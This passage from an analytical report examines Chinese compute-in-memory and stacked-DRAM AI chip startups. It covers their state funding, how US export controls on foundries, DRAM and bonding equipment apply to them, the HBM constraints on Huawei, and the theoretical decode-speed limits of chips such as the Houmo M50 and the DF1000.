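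The timing fits a response to the controls, but Chinese planners might have added storage-compute integration to the new Five-Year Plan even without them. The chip entry in the previous plan, from March 2021, did not include the technology. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, notes that the new plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. It is also the first since large language models became popular, which made memory bandwidth a much bigger problem in every country.

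The chip entry doesn't explain why it includes compute-in-memory. Elsewhere, the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields where China's supply chains are weak, and it lists chips first. This much stronger language clearly reads as a response to dependence on foreign suppliers. But the promise covers the whole chip industry, as well as machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

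### Other policy documents

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies issued on 8 October 2023, calls for "the integrated design of computing and storage". The phrase comes in a passage about storage networks and the right ratio of storage to computing in data centres, so it seems to concern how engineers combine servers with storage systems and is probably not support for compute-in-memory.

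The same plan's glossary lists the separation of storage and compute as a feature of advanced storage. This is compatible with compute-in-memory, since a data centre can keep its drives apart from its servers while placing each processor right next to its memory. The plan's targets for 2025 include 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of total computing power and 1,800 exabytes of storage. A conventional GPU would count towards the computing target just as well as a storage-compute chip.

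The State Council called for progress on AI chips and very large computing clusters in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, but did not single out storage-compute integration. The opinions may still help Houmo indirectly, because they include a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and some of those devices will need a chip that runs models locally.

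Houmo's founder, Wu Qiang, told KrASIA in 2025 that the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, had also held closed-door meetings on compute-in-memory, which Houmo attended. He said the technology now belonged to a group of frontier chip technologies that includes photonic and quantum computing. Neither of those is close to replacing an Nvidia accelerator, so if officials saw compute-in-memory the same way, they were thinking of it as a long-term research bet. The wording of the Five-Year Plan, which asks for applications as well as breakthroughs, suggests that they may since have come to expect results sooner.

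State research on compute-in-memory began before the export controls. In 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation was already inviting proposals on devices and computing architectures for the "post-Moore era", which include compute-in-memory. More recently, the Institute of Computing Technology, a state institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, released open-source software that helps generate a chip's architecture and fit AI models onto it (*Storage and Computing Integrated Chip EDA Toolchain*, 2025). The software could save a new company some of the years that Houmo spent writing its own tools. The institute's stated motive is the memory wall, which American chip designers also face.

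### State shareholders

Houmo received state money when other funding was scarce. Wu told KrASIA that from late 2022 the Chinese capital market cooled and American investors stopped backing Chinese chip companies. In July 2024 Houmo completed a round worth hundreds of millions of yuan, with investment from funds under China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator (Gabriella, 2024, *HOUMO.AI nabs hundreds of millions of yuan for AI chip development*). The amount that came from China Mobile is not public. China Mobile's research institute also signed an agreement to help develop the chips and bring them into mass production.

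China Mobile had commercial reasons to invest. Wu said the company was interested partly because of edge computing in telecoms networks, where operators hope to combine 5G with AI. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (战投观察, 2026), a comparison of three state funds, describes China Mobile's "chain leader" fund as a way to buy capabilities for the operator's own supply chain rather than to earn a financial return. The fund has 26 billion yuan and has invested in 58 companies, about 43 of them in AI, robotics or quantum technology.

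In April 2025 China Mobile chose 21 of these companies for an AI alliance and put six of them, including Houmo, in a group for computing power. Of the other five in that group, two build quantum computers, one works on optical computing, and one, Moore Threads, makes conventional GPUs. The fund has backed nine quantum companies in all, and its managers seem to have wanted a stake in a wide range of approaches that might work.

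The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, has backed a similar range of companies. Its 13 investments in AI computing include Nano-core Chip, the Hangzhou startup that combines stacked memory with compute-in-memory, and Tsingmicro, whose reconfigurable chips come from the same Tsinghua University research as Dongfang Suanxin's. But the best-known companies among the 13, such as MetaX and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin, make more conventional accelerators.

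The National AI Industry Investment Fund is larger and discloses less. It started in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, of which 60 billion came from the third phase of the national chip fund, the state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. On 19 October 2026 an official from the industry ministry said the AI fund had invested in a number of good projects, but gave no names or amounts. 战投观察 used company registrations and press reports to trace about 16 investments, with disclosed amounts totalling about 5.4 billion yuan. More than two-fifths of that went to two AI model developers, with about 980 million yuan going to DeepSeek and 1.4 billion to Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business.

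It is unclear whether the AI fund owns part of Dongfang Suanxin. The South China Morning Post lists the fund among the keywords of both its July 2026 articles on the company, by Cao and by Chen, alongside companies such as Xiaomi and JD.com. The fund may be listed because it is a shareholder, but a keyword is weak evidence and gives no amount. DIGITIMES's *Tsinghua chip veteran’s US$1.8bn 3D AI chip startup targets China’s GPU gap* (2026) gives the company's valuation as 12.2 billion yuan. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would cost about 610 million yuan, or 1 per cent of the fund, so a national fund can become an important shareholder in such a startup without making it a priority.

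Suanmiao, which relies on mature Chinese processes, is the clearest case of state backing for stacked memory. It started in November 2022, a month after the first round of controls. 杨 (2026), in *AI芯片创企算苗科技融资近20亿，北京国资参投*, names E-Town Capital, the investment company of a Beijing development zone, among the city and district investors that led its latest rounds. An earlier round included CDB Capital, part of the state-owned China Development Bank. Private investors such as Source Code Capital and Lenovo's venture arm also funded it.

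Witinmem's funding rounds with known amounts total 500 million yuan. Even if the state had provided all of it, that would be less than the AI fund spent on DeepSeek and Kling together.

### Government customers and local support

The state can also help a chip company by buying its products. Under a programme called *xinchuang*, Chinese government offices and state-owned companies are replacing foreign computers and software with domestic ones. In the Five-Year Plan, the state promises to buy more products based on Chinese innovation and to give better support to the first buyers of new equipment. A State Council notice of September 2025 set a rule for government contracts on which domestic and foreign products compete. Since January 2026, the buyer has had to take 20 per cent off the domestic bid before comparing prices, so a Chinese laptop that costs 10,000 yuan is treated as if it cost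 8,000.

China Great Wall's N90 Pro, the laptop with Houmo's M50, is aimed at this market. 母 describes it as fully self-reliant and reports that it draws only 0.35 watts on standby, because the AI module wakes only when the user needs it. Houmo has not disclosed who manufactures the M50, so "self-reliant" may apply to its design but not its production. *Xinchuang* buyers could choose any other Chinese chip that runs a model locally, so the programme favours Houmo over Qualcomm but not over its Chinese rivals.

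SenseTime's M50-based box is meant partly for subdistrict offices, the lowest level of city government. The company claims that the box cuts the time needed to analyze documents from 3–5 hours to 3–5 minutes. China has about 9,000 such offices, so selling one box to each would help a chip company but hardly sustain it. Laptops for several million civil servants would be a far bigger market.

Local governments offer help besides money. E-Town, the development zone in south-east Beijing that backs Suanmiao, also recruited Houmo. At Houmo's partner conference in October 2026, Li Yantao, a senior official of the zone, called the company a key storage-compute company that the zone had made it a priority to attract. According to Yang, the investors will connect Suanmiao with manufacturers, packaging firms and model developers in the zone, and help it obtain supplies and production capacity. SMIC,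 China's largest contract chipmaker, has factories in the zone. For a startup that depends on Chinese factories, reserved production capacity could be worth more than another few hundred million yuan.

Shanghai's Pudong district promotes a cluster of companies working on three-dimensional chips. China Daily expects Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 to give the cluster "fresh momentum". Pudong's chip businesses of every kind had a combined output of more than 360 billion yuan in 2025, about a fifth of the national total. The district has not said how much it spends on the 3D cluster.

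### A strategy against the controls, or one bet among many?

Some observers see this as a deliberate strategy to make the controls irrelevant, and there is evidence for that view. China Daily, a state newspaper, introduces the DF1000 by referring to tightening "external supply chain constraints" and explains that the design doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Dongfang Suanxin's Wei Shaojun also holds a senior post in the national semiconductor association. Four months after Wei's speech on 14nm logic and stacked DRAM, the Five-Year Plan listed storage-compute integration and three-dimensional integration side by side.

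None of this shows that the central government has adopted Wei's plan. The association represents companies and doesn't make policy, and Wei has a business to promote. If Beijing were relying on stacked memory to replace Nvidia, there would probably be a production target, a dedicated programme or large orders from state data centres, but none of these has appeared in public. Its visible response to the shortage of computing power is to link many accelerators so closely that they work almost as one machine. KrASIA describes these systems, called "supernodes", as central to China's plans for cloud AI, and Huawei is among the companies that build them. The Five-Year Plan also proposes studying the construction of very large AI clusters.

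The sums also point towards one bet among many:

| Fund, project or company | Billion yuan | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase | 344 | Registered capital, for the whole chip industry |
| YMTC (flash memory) | About 160 | Total investment |
| CXMT's first DRAM base in Hefei | 150 | Total investment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 | Capital, nearly all from the chip fund's third phase |
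| China Mobile's "chain leader" fund | 26 | Capital, spread over 58 companies |
| Houmo | About 2 to 9 | November 2026 round, state and private |
| Nano-core Chip | Over 2 | Two rounds, all investors |
| Suanmiao | Nearly 2 | One year of funding, state and private |
| Witinmem | 0.5 | Rounds with known amounts, all investors |

The figures for the two memory makers come from 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper under the industry ministry, and include money from all sources. The storage-compute startups' known funding, including MemSilicon's 400 million yuan and Houmo's 2024 round, totals between 7 and 15 billion yuan. Dongfang Suanxin has not published how much it has raised, but investors are unlikely to have put in more than its valuation of 12.2 billion yuan. Adding that full amount would bring the startups' total to at most about 27 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the cost of CXMT's first base.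 Much of the startups' funding came from private investors.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in priority, because factories cost far more than chip designs. Moore Threads, a designer of conventional GPUs, raised 8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025. Houmo's latest round may have been almost as large. So among companies that only design chips, storage-compute startups are no longer a fringe interest. State support for Huawei is harder to quantify, because much of it comes as orders and political backing. But Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan of its own money on research and development in 2024, at least six times the total that storage-compute startups have probably raised.

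Some caution is needed because the government has good reasons to hide a programme that the US might target, and it already conceals most of what the AI fund does. It is quite possible that the government is hiding a design programme worth a few billion yuan, but much less likely that it is hiding spending on the scale of CXMT, since someone would notice the factories.

People in the Chinese industry also have doubts. Wu, who has every reason to promote the technology, told KrASIA that the field is divided over how to build compute-in-memory chips, including which type of memory to use, and how to make a business of them. 母 writes that edge AI still has to find real demand, become pleasant to use and turn into a profitable business. Wei regards limited access to advanced processes as the industry's ultimate limit, even though Wei leads a programme meant to make such processes unnecessary.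 The Five-Year Plan tells officials to curb "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition among companies doing the same thing. At least five startups now stack DRAM on logic, and Beijing and Shanghai are each promoting their own.

The central government seems to treat storage-compute integration as one of many bets, while a few local governments and state investors have made larger commitments to particular companies. The bet could still be a response to the controls, as are most of the other items in the plan's chip entry, including domestic equipment and better mature processes. Beijing doesn't need to believe that any one of them will succeed.

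The state may have helped stacked chips most with money it spent for other reasons. Dongfang Suanxin says it uses only Chinese suppliers, so it needs DRAM wafers from a Chinese factory, and CXMT is by far the country's largest DRAM maker. But CXMT is also trying to produce HBM, which Huawei needs for its accelerators. If there are not enough wafers for both, officials may have to decide whether Huawei or the startups get them first.

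## The view that the controls still bind through manufacturing

Storage-compute designs may let Chinese companies do without HBM and the newest logic processes, but a factory still has to make the chips. Sceptics can argue that these designs replace one restricted input with several others. A chip with bonded DRAM needs two kinds of wafer, machines to join them and software to design the pair, and foreign companies are important at almost every step.

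### From design software to a finished chip

| Step | Chinese suppliers | Foreign dependence | Main US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Empyrean, and tools that startups write themselves | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Licences for software that designs packages with several chips |
| Logic wafers | SMIC; XMC for older processes | TSMC and Samsung for wafers; American, Dutch and Japanese tools for SMIC | Foundry rule abroad and equipment rules at home, both from 16/14nm down |
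| DRAM wafers | CXMT | Powerchip (PSMC) in Taiwan for wafers; foreign tools for CXMT | Equipment rules for factories that make "advanced" DRAM |
| Bonding and thinning | XMC for the service; Naura and Hwatsing for tools | EV Group, Besi, DISCO | Few direct controls, except on tools for vertical connections |
| Packaging and test | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Foundry rule, for advanced dies made abroad |

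An SRAM chip such as Houmo's M50 has the shorter supply chain. Its arithmetic arrays use the same kind of transistors as the rest of the die, so an ordinary logic factory can make them, and the separate DRAM is a standard product that the controls mostly don't cover. Few of the rules matter at 28nm. At 12nm or 14nm, the designer has to choose between a foreign factory, which must follow the foundry rule, and SMIC, which needs a licence to buy American equipment for production lines at those nodes.

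The designer of a stacked chip also has to order DRAM whose copper pads line up exactly with those on the logic wafer, so neither factory can use a standard product. Changing the DRAM supplier means redesigning at least one of the two wafers, and probably both.

American companies dominate chip design software. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction in early July. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, also lists certain software for designing multi-chip packages among the items that BIS controlled in December 2024. That rule affects stacked chips more than a single SRAM die. Chinese tools can fill some of the gaps, and Houmo wrote its own when the standard ones couldn't test its arrays. Poorer software would probably lead to longer development times and more failed trial chips.

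### What a startup can order from TSMC or Samsung

Until 2025, a contract chipmaker mostly had to judge for itself whether a customer's design was a restricted AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told chipmakers to be suspicious of designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, explains why this failed. Some chips with fewer transistors were still fast enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company combine several in one package, and contracts sometimes prevented the factory from examining the design at all.

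According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

BIS therefore based the new rule on two things that are easier to verify, the process node and the number of transistors. The rule covers logic chips made at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that most such processes use. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the resulting presumption: the factory must treat the chip as a controlled accelerator meant for data centres, whatever the customer says about it. The January 2025 rule gave the factory three ways to overcome this presumption:

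1. The designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorised".
2. The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and certifies that the transistor count is below a limit.
3. A packaging company on a second approved list certifies the same thing.

The first way is closed to Chinese startups. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and excluded any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS said such companies could be pressured to give factories false information. Authorised status was for designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries. Wilson Sonsini explains that since 13 April 2026 even those designers have had to apply for approval, and their temporary status lasts 180 days.

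The other two ways depend on the transistor limit. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, gives it as 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS presumably saw HBM as a sign that a chip was meant for large AI models, and therefore set a looser limit for packages without HBM.

A small chip on an old process would fall well below the limit of 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's V100 has 21 billion transistors on a 12nm die of 815 square millimetres. At that density, 30 billion transistors would need about 1,160 square millimetres, which is more than standard equipment can print as one die. Almost any single-die chip at 12nm or 14nm would therefore pass. Nvidia's H100, made on a 4nm process, has 80 billion transistors in about the same area as the V100. At that density, a chip would reach the limit at around 300 square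 millimetres.

Suppose Houmo wanted TSMC to make an edge chip on 12nm. TSMC would start by presuming that the chip was a controlled accelerator. If TSMC packaged the chip in Taiwan and certified that it had, for example, 8 billion transistors, the presumption would no longer apply, and TSMC could ship it to China if the chip also stayed below the ordinary performance thresholds. But TSMC could not send the wafers to JCET, China's largest packaging company, because BIS doesn't approve packagers headquartered in China. Samsung could do the same work on its 14nm process. The startup would still get its chip, but it would pay more for packaging and reveal more about its design.

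Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 appears to exceed the transistor limits. Its speed suggests that it has four large dies, which would contain more than 80 billion logic transistors, twice the highest limit. The looser limits might not apply anyway, because it is unclear whether a DRAM layer bonded to logic counts as HBM. According to Cleary Gottlieb, BIS controls HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and Alibaba's bonded DRAM delivered about 2.3. A cautious factory would probably ask BIS before making such a chip.

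According to Morrison Foerster's client alert, the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also reduced the ways contract chipmakers can overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved the designer.

The foundry rule doesn't affect chips made on older planar processes, such as PIMCHIP's 28nm chips and Witinmem's 40nm ones. Its main effect on compute-in-memory startups is to push production of large chips at 14nm and below back to China, where SMIC has to make them with whatever equipment it can get.

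### When DRAM counts as advanced

BIS also restricts the equipment that Chinese factories can buy if they make DRAM that meets its definition of "advanced". This restriction doesn't stop a Chinese startup from buying the DRAM those factories make.

In October 2022 BIS set the threshold at a half-pitch of 18nm, which is half the spacing between the finest repeated lines. In December 2024 it replaced this with limits on the size of a memory cell and on the density of the whole die, partly because factories can increase density without thinner lines. It soon tightened both. According to Cleary Gottlieb, DRAM now counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests:

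- its cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres;
- it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre;
- it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die.

A DRAM cell usually takes up about 6*F*², where *F* is the half-pitch. For 18nm DRAM, that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. For the 25nm DRAM in Alibaba's chip, the cell area is about 0.0038 square micrometres.

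| DRAM | Estimated cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | Advanced under the first two tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's bonded DRAM, 25nm | 0.0038 | 0.06 | No |
| Ordinary 18nm-class DRAM | 0.0019 | About 0.19 | Yes, because of its cell area |

DRAM cells are often a little larger than the process name implies, so some 18nm-class DRAM may be close to the limit. But Wei Shaojun's proposal to combine 14nm logic with 18nm DRAM probably uses two processes that BIS classes as advanced. Calling them "mature" is fair by the standards of TSMC or Samsung, but misleading as a description of what the controls allow.

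Alibaba showed that stacked memory also works with older DRAM, and a factory that makes only older DRAM faces much lighter restrictions. But a layer at Alibaba's density holds only about a third as much data as a layer of ordinary 18nm DRAM.

Adding layers could make up the difference, but the third test then becomes a problem. The pads between two bonded wafers don't pass through the silicon, so one layer of DRAM needs relatively few connections that do. With two layers, data from the far layer has to pass through the near one. If the DF1000 has four dies and each connection carries a billion bits a second, each die needs about 12,800 data connections. If two layers shared these equally, 6,400 would pass through the near layer, more than twice the limit. A factory could therefore make 25nm DRAM and still lose access to American tools because of how it stacked the dies.

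### China's first stacked-DRAM business

The best evidence on how a Chinese company obtains these parts comes from UniIC, a DRAM designer in Xi'an that has no factories. It has developed three generations of stacked memory, which it calls SeDRAM. In an April 2024 reply to regulators, written while it was applying to have its shares traded, UniIC described in unusual detail who bought the chips and who made them.

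Sales of stacked products were 595 million yuan in 2021 and 748 million in 2022, then fell to about 64,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2023. All three main customers used or resold the chips for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which at the time depended mostly on memory bandwidth. The market disappeared after Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining in September 2022.

Chinese companies had therefore mass-produced logic bonded to DRAM five years before the DF1000's launch. But a mining machine can tolerate an occasional wrong answer, because the network rejects it. An AI accelerator needs larger dies, more memory and much greater reliability.

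For two of the three customers, the reply traces each stage of production:

| Stage | Supplier | Share of outsourced cost |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | PSMC, Taiwan | 36% |
| 55nm logic wafers and bonding | XMC, Wuhan | 38% |
| Packaging and final testing | SPIL, almost entirely in Taiwan | 19% |
| Packaging and final testing | JCET, China and Singapore | 6% |
| Wafer testing | Terapower in Taiwan and Unimos in Shanghai | 1% |

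About 55 per cent of the money went to factories in Taiwan. Packaging could move to the mainland, because JCET was already doing part of it. The DRAM would be harder to replace. For the third customer, SMIC made the logic on a 40nm process, but XMC still did the bonding.

XMC, then a subsidiary of the flash maker YMTC, was the only company on the mainland that bonded wafers for UniIC in those years. It charged roughly 6,000 to 7,700 yuan a wafer. UniIC paid XMC 134 million yuan for the stacked business in 2021, so XMC can't have bonded more than about 22,000 wafers for it that year. Because the sum also includes logic wafers, the true number was probably less than half that, which is a small industrial volume.

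The reply also lists smaller projects, which suggest UniIC helped with several of the early AI designs. One, from 2020, was a near-memory chip for recommendation systems, almost certainly Alibaba's. Another brought in 27 million yuan in 2022 for a "software-defined near-DRAM computing chip". This closely matches Wei's approach, so the unnamed customer may have been connected with Tsinghua.

UniIC (紫光国芯) still depends on Taiwan. Its annual report, *2025 年度报告* (2026), shows that 35 per cent of its purchases came from the Powerchip group, which includes PSMC. UniIC warns investors that geopolitics or trade policy could interrupt its supplies. Its largest customer across all products was the distributor CECport, with 27 per cent of sales. Total revenue reached 1.83 billion yuan, but the report doesn't separate stacked DRAM from other wafers, chips and design services, so it is unclear whether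 AI customers have replaced the miners.

UniIC's plans suggest that stacking is still its smaller business. The company applied in 2026 to list on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Of the 1.15 billion yuan it hopes to raise, about 220 million would go to custom memory, which probably includes SeDRAM, and 517 million to standard memory (何, 2026, *紫光国芯拟IPO 将加码存储芯片研发*).

Another Chinese DRAM company is in a similar position to UniIC. It has developed wafer-on-wafer stacking and has a long-term partnership with PSMC, according to a draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's website (HKEX, 2026). American rules may not prevent PSMC from selling its older DRAM to such companies, but Taiwan's government could. Dongfang Suanxin says it uses only Chinese suppliers, which would avoid this risk but leave it dependent on CXMT or a smaller Chinese factory.

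### The tools that join the wafers

Bonding is the weakest point in the controls. In an appendix on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI finds that Chinese factories can still import most of the machines needed for hybrid bonding. The controls don't cover the machines that join whole wafers, which EV Group makes in Austria, or those that place single dies on a wafer, in which Besi of the Netherlands leads. Grinding machines from Japan's DISCO face only limited restrictions.

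The controls are tighter on vertical connections through the silicon. The equipment that fills them with metal needs a licence, as does some of the equipment that etches them. A factory can avoid most of this work if it joins just two wafers, but not if it adds a third or fourth. Epoch concludes that manufacturers have fewer options at the point where the engineering gets hard.

That assessment may slightly understate the controls on two-layer chips. Epoch lists the machines that inspect bonds as uncontrolled, but Cleary Gottlieb says BIS has restricted some inspection equipment for patterned 300mm wafers. An American company also needs a licence to supply almost any tool to a site that makes 14nm logic or advanced DRAM, even if the tool itself is uncontrolled. A startup would therefore find it easier to have its wafers bonded at a separate site that makes neither.

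Chinese factories seem to be buying equipment while they can. Besi's share of sales from China rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Factories will use some of those machines to make other products, so the figure is only a rough sign of interest in stacked chips. Chinese toolmakers are also catching up. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes the polishing machines that flatten wafers before bonding. If Washington persuaded Austria and the Netherlands to restrict exports of bonding machines, the restrictions would delay Chinese projects, but the delay would be shorter the later they came.

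### HBM and Huawei's output

The strongest evidence that the controls still limit Chinese production comes from Huawei, because it is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year. Epoch identifies HBM as the main limit.

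| Ascend model | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only about one chip in six would use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

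For this estimate, Epoch infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. The split between models is also uncertain, although the total matches the 1.5 million that the Wall Street Journal reported. The broad conclusion holds even at the most favourable end of Epoch's range, where Huawei's output is 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

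The 950PR shows what Huawei does when it can't get enough HBM. It has the same logic die as the 950DT, but its slower memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for reading prompts, which needs less bandwidth, and keeps its HBM for decode. Bonded DRAM could provide high bandwidth without HBM. The estimated HBM shortage is the best evidence that the HBM controls are powerful, and it is also why Chinese companies want an alternative.

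### Could stacking add capacity?

Supporters of stacked memory can reply that the design uses resources Huawei doesn't need. Huawei's newest chips use SMIC's 5–7nm-class processes and HBM, while Dongfang Suanxin uses 14nm logic and ordinary DRAM cells. If the two supply chains were separate, every DF1000 would add to China's total.

The number of wafers is small enough to make this plausible. A standard 300mm wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 68 per cent of the bonded dies work, as in the earlier example, and each card needs four, then one logic wafer and one DRAM wafer yield about 11 cards. Matching a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would take roughly 167,000 DF1000s, or about 1,300 wafers of each type a month.

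CXMT could easily supply that much DRAM. Epoch cites estimates that CXMT will be starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, and that HBM accounts for about 9 per cent of its capacity. This implies a total of about 330,000 DRAM wafers a month, of which the startup would need less than half a per cent. It also suggests that the main constraints on Chinese HBM are converting production lines and stacking the dies successfully, not a lack of DRAM wafers. A design that skips those steps could therefore add capacity.

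Stacking doesn't save much DRAM, though. Huawei's 950DT with 96 gigabytes has four HBM stacks. If each contains eight dies of about 115 square millimetres, the chip uses around 3,700 square millimetres of DRAM. The DF1000, which has 60 per cent more bandwidth but less capacity, probably uses about 3,200. If stacked chips ever reached Huawei's volumes, they would need about as many DRAM wafers as HBM does.

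The bigger difficulty in 2026 is strong demand for DRAM. Prices have risen sharply since the second half of 2025 because demand exceeds supply, according to the CXMT prospectus cited by China Electronics News (2026). *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) reports that CXMT's first-quarter revenue rose 719 per cent from a year earlier to 50.8 billion yuan, almost half of which was profit. UniIC increased its prepayments to suppliers fifteenfold during 2025, to 149 million yuan, to secure scarce supplies.

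A data-centre startup could probably afford these prices. CXMT's revenue works out at 50,000 yuan or more per wafer, so the DRAM for one DF1000 would cost around 5,000 yuan. Epoch puts the likely price of a 950DT at 20,000 dollars, or about 140,000 yuan, so even doubling the memory price would hardly matter for a competing card. The problem is persuading CXMT to take the order. Bonded DRAM needs its own design, masks and tests, and CXMT can already sell its standard products at very high margins. It might not want to divert engineers to a customer that needs a thousand wafers a month, unless the state asked it to.

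Houmo, by contrast, can buy standard DRAM, but its chips compete on price. At three dollars a gigabyte, roughly the price before the shortage, the M50's maximum of 48 gigabytes would cost 144 dollars. That may already be more than the chip itself, and the shortage has since raised memory prices. An SRAM design is therefore fairly safe from the HBM controls but still exposed to the global memory market.

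CXMT will have money to expand. In July 2026 it expected to raise about 57.9 billion yuan from its share offering, nearly twice the 29.5 billion it had planned to spend, according to the offering notice in China Securities Journal (2026). Analysts cited by Epoch expect its DRAM capacity to triple by 2030. But new production lines take years to build, and the equipment rules make building them slower and more expensive.

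Logic wafers could be the harder constraint. SMIC's 14nm and 7nm-class processes use much of the same equipment, so their supply chains aren't really separate. A wafer of Huawei's 950 dies, at about 400 square millimetres each, holds enough dies for around 70 chips before defects. A wafer of DF1000 dies holds enough for 16 cards of similar speed. If SMIC moved equipment from Huawei's chips to 14nm, it would lose about three-quarters of the arithmetic capacity per wafer. The actual loss would be smaller, because 14nm wafers need fewer production steps and probably have fewer defects. Dongfang Suanxin could avoid the conflict by moving to 28nm, where China has plenty of capacity, but its chips would then be slower or need even more silicon.

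Bonding capacity may also become scarce. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding in a phone processor this year, long before it reaches the Ascend line in 2030. If Huawei put such processors in 20 million phones a year, it would need several thousand pairs of bonded wafers a month, more than the startup in this example would need. Making the phone chips would give Chinese factories valuable practice, but they would probably serve Huawei first.

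Whether stacking adds capacity therefore depends largely on timing. While HBM is the main limit, a 14nm wafer with bonded DRAM may be more useful than a 7nm-class wafer without fast memory. Epoch expects this to change by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's Chinese suppliers in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times to 11 times, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from about 3 times to 9. Fast logic would then be scarcer than memory, and a design that uses extra logic wafers to avoid HBM would be much less attractive. Dongfang Suanxin expects to deliver its first thousand cards at the end of 2026, which leaves it about two years to reach large volumes.

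## Whether these chips could replace accelerators for running models

The claim that storage-compute chips can replace Nvidia's accelerators may mean that a DF1000 can take over an H200's work in a data centre, that a desktop box with an M50 can answer some of the questions its owner now sends to a data centre, or that an earphone chip can do a useful job that nobody would have sent to an accelerator. The export controls would lose much of their force if the first were true, but almost none if only the last were. Most of the firms haven't published independent tests, but a few published specifications are enough to work out what their chips can't do.

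### The ceiling for a single user

During decode, a chip has to read all of the model's active weights to produce each token. This sets a limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The formula assumes that the chip serves one person, each pass through the weights yields one token, and the whole model fits in the chip's main memory. It ignores the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, which is small in a short conversation. It also assumes that the chip reaches its full advertised bandwidth, but real chips fall short of it.

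A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights stored at four bits each, they take up 35 gigabytes.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Houmo M50 | 153.6 GB/s | 4.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 46 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 114 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4 TB/s | 114 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 137 |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | 6.4 TB/s | 183, if its memory holds the model |

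Most adults read about five or six tokens a second, so the M50 would generate text slightly slower than its user could read it. The delay would be much more annoying with a model that reasons at length before it answers, since 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take over seven minutes. Compute-in-memory doesn't affect this maximum speed, which would be the same for a conventional chip with the same DRAM.

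The DF1000's ceiling is a third higher than the H200's, so for this kind of work Wei Shaojun is right that an old manufacturing process doesn't have to be a handicap.

### Lenovo's 50 tokens a second

One widely repeated claim seems to exceed this limit. In July 2026, 智东西 reported that Lenovo's P7, the palm-sized box with an M50, could run models of up to 122 billion weights and reached 50 tokens a second offline. At that speed, the M50 could read only about 3 gigabytes per token. A dense model with 122 billion weights takes up 61 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which would limit the M50 to 2.5 tokens a second.

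The article gives the size and the speed in separate sentences and doesn't name the model. Both figures date from a product launch in May, according to IT之家's *联想P7 AI主机1024开启预约* (2026). By October, 快科技's *联想AI主机P7预览版亮相 搭载国产双芯 可本地运行千亿级大模型* (2026) had put them in one sentence, which makes it look as if Lenovo measured the speed on the largest model.

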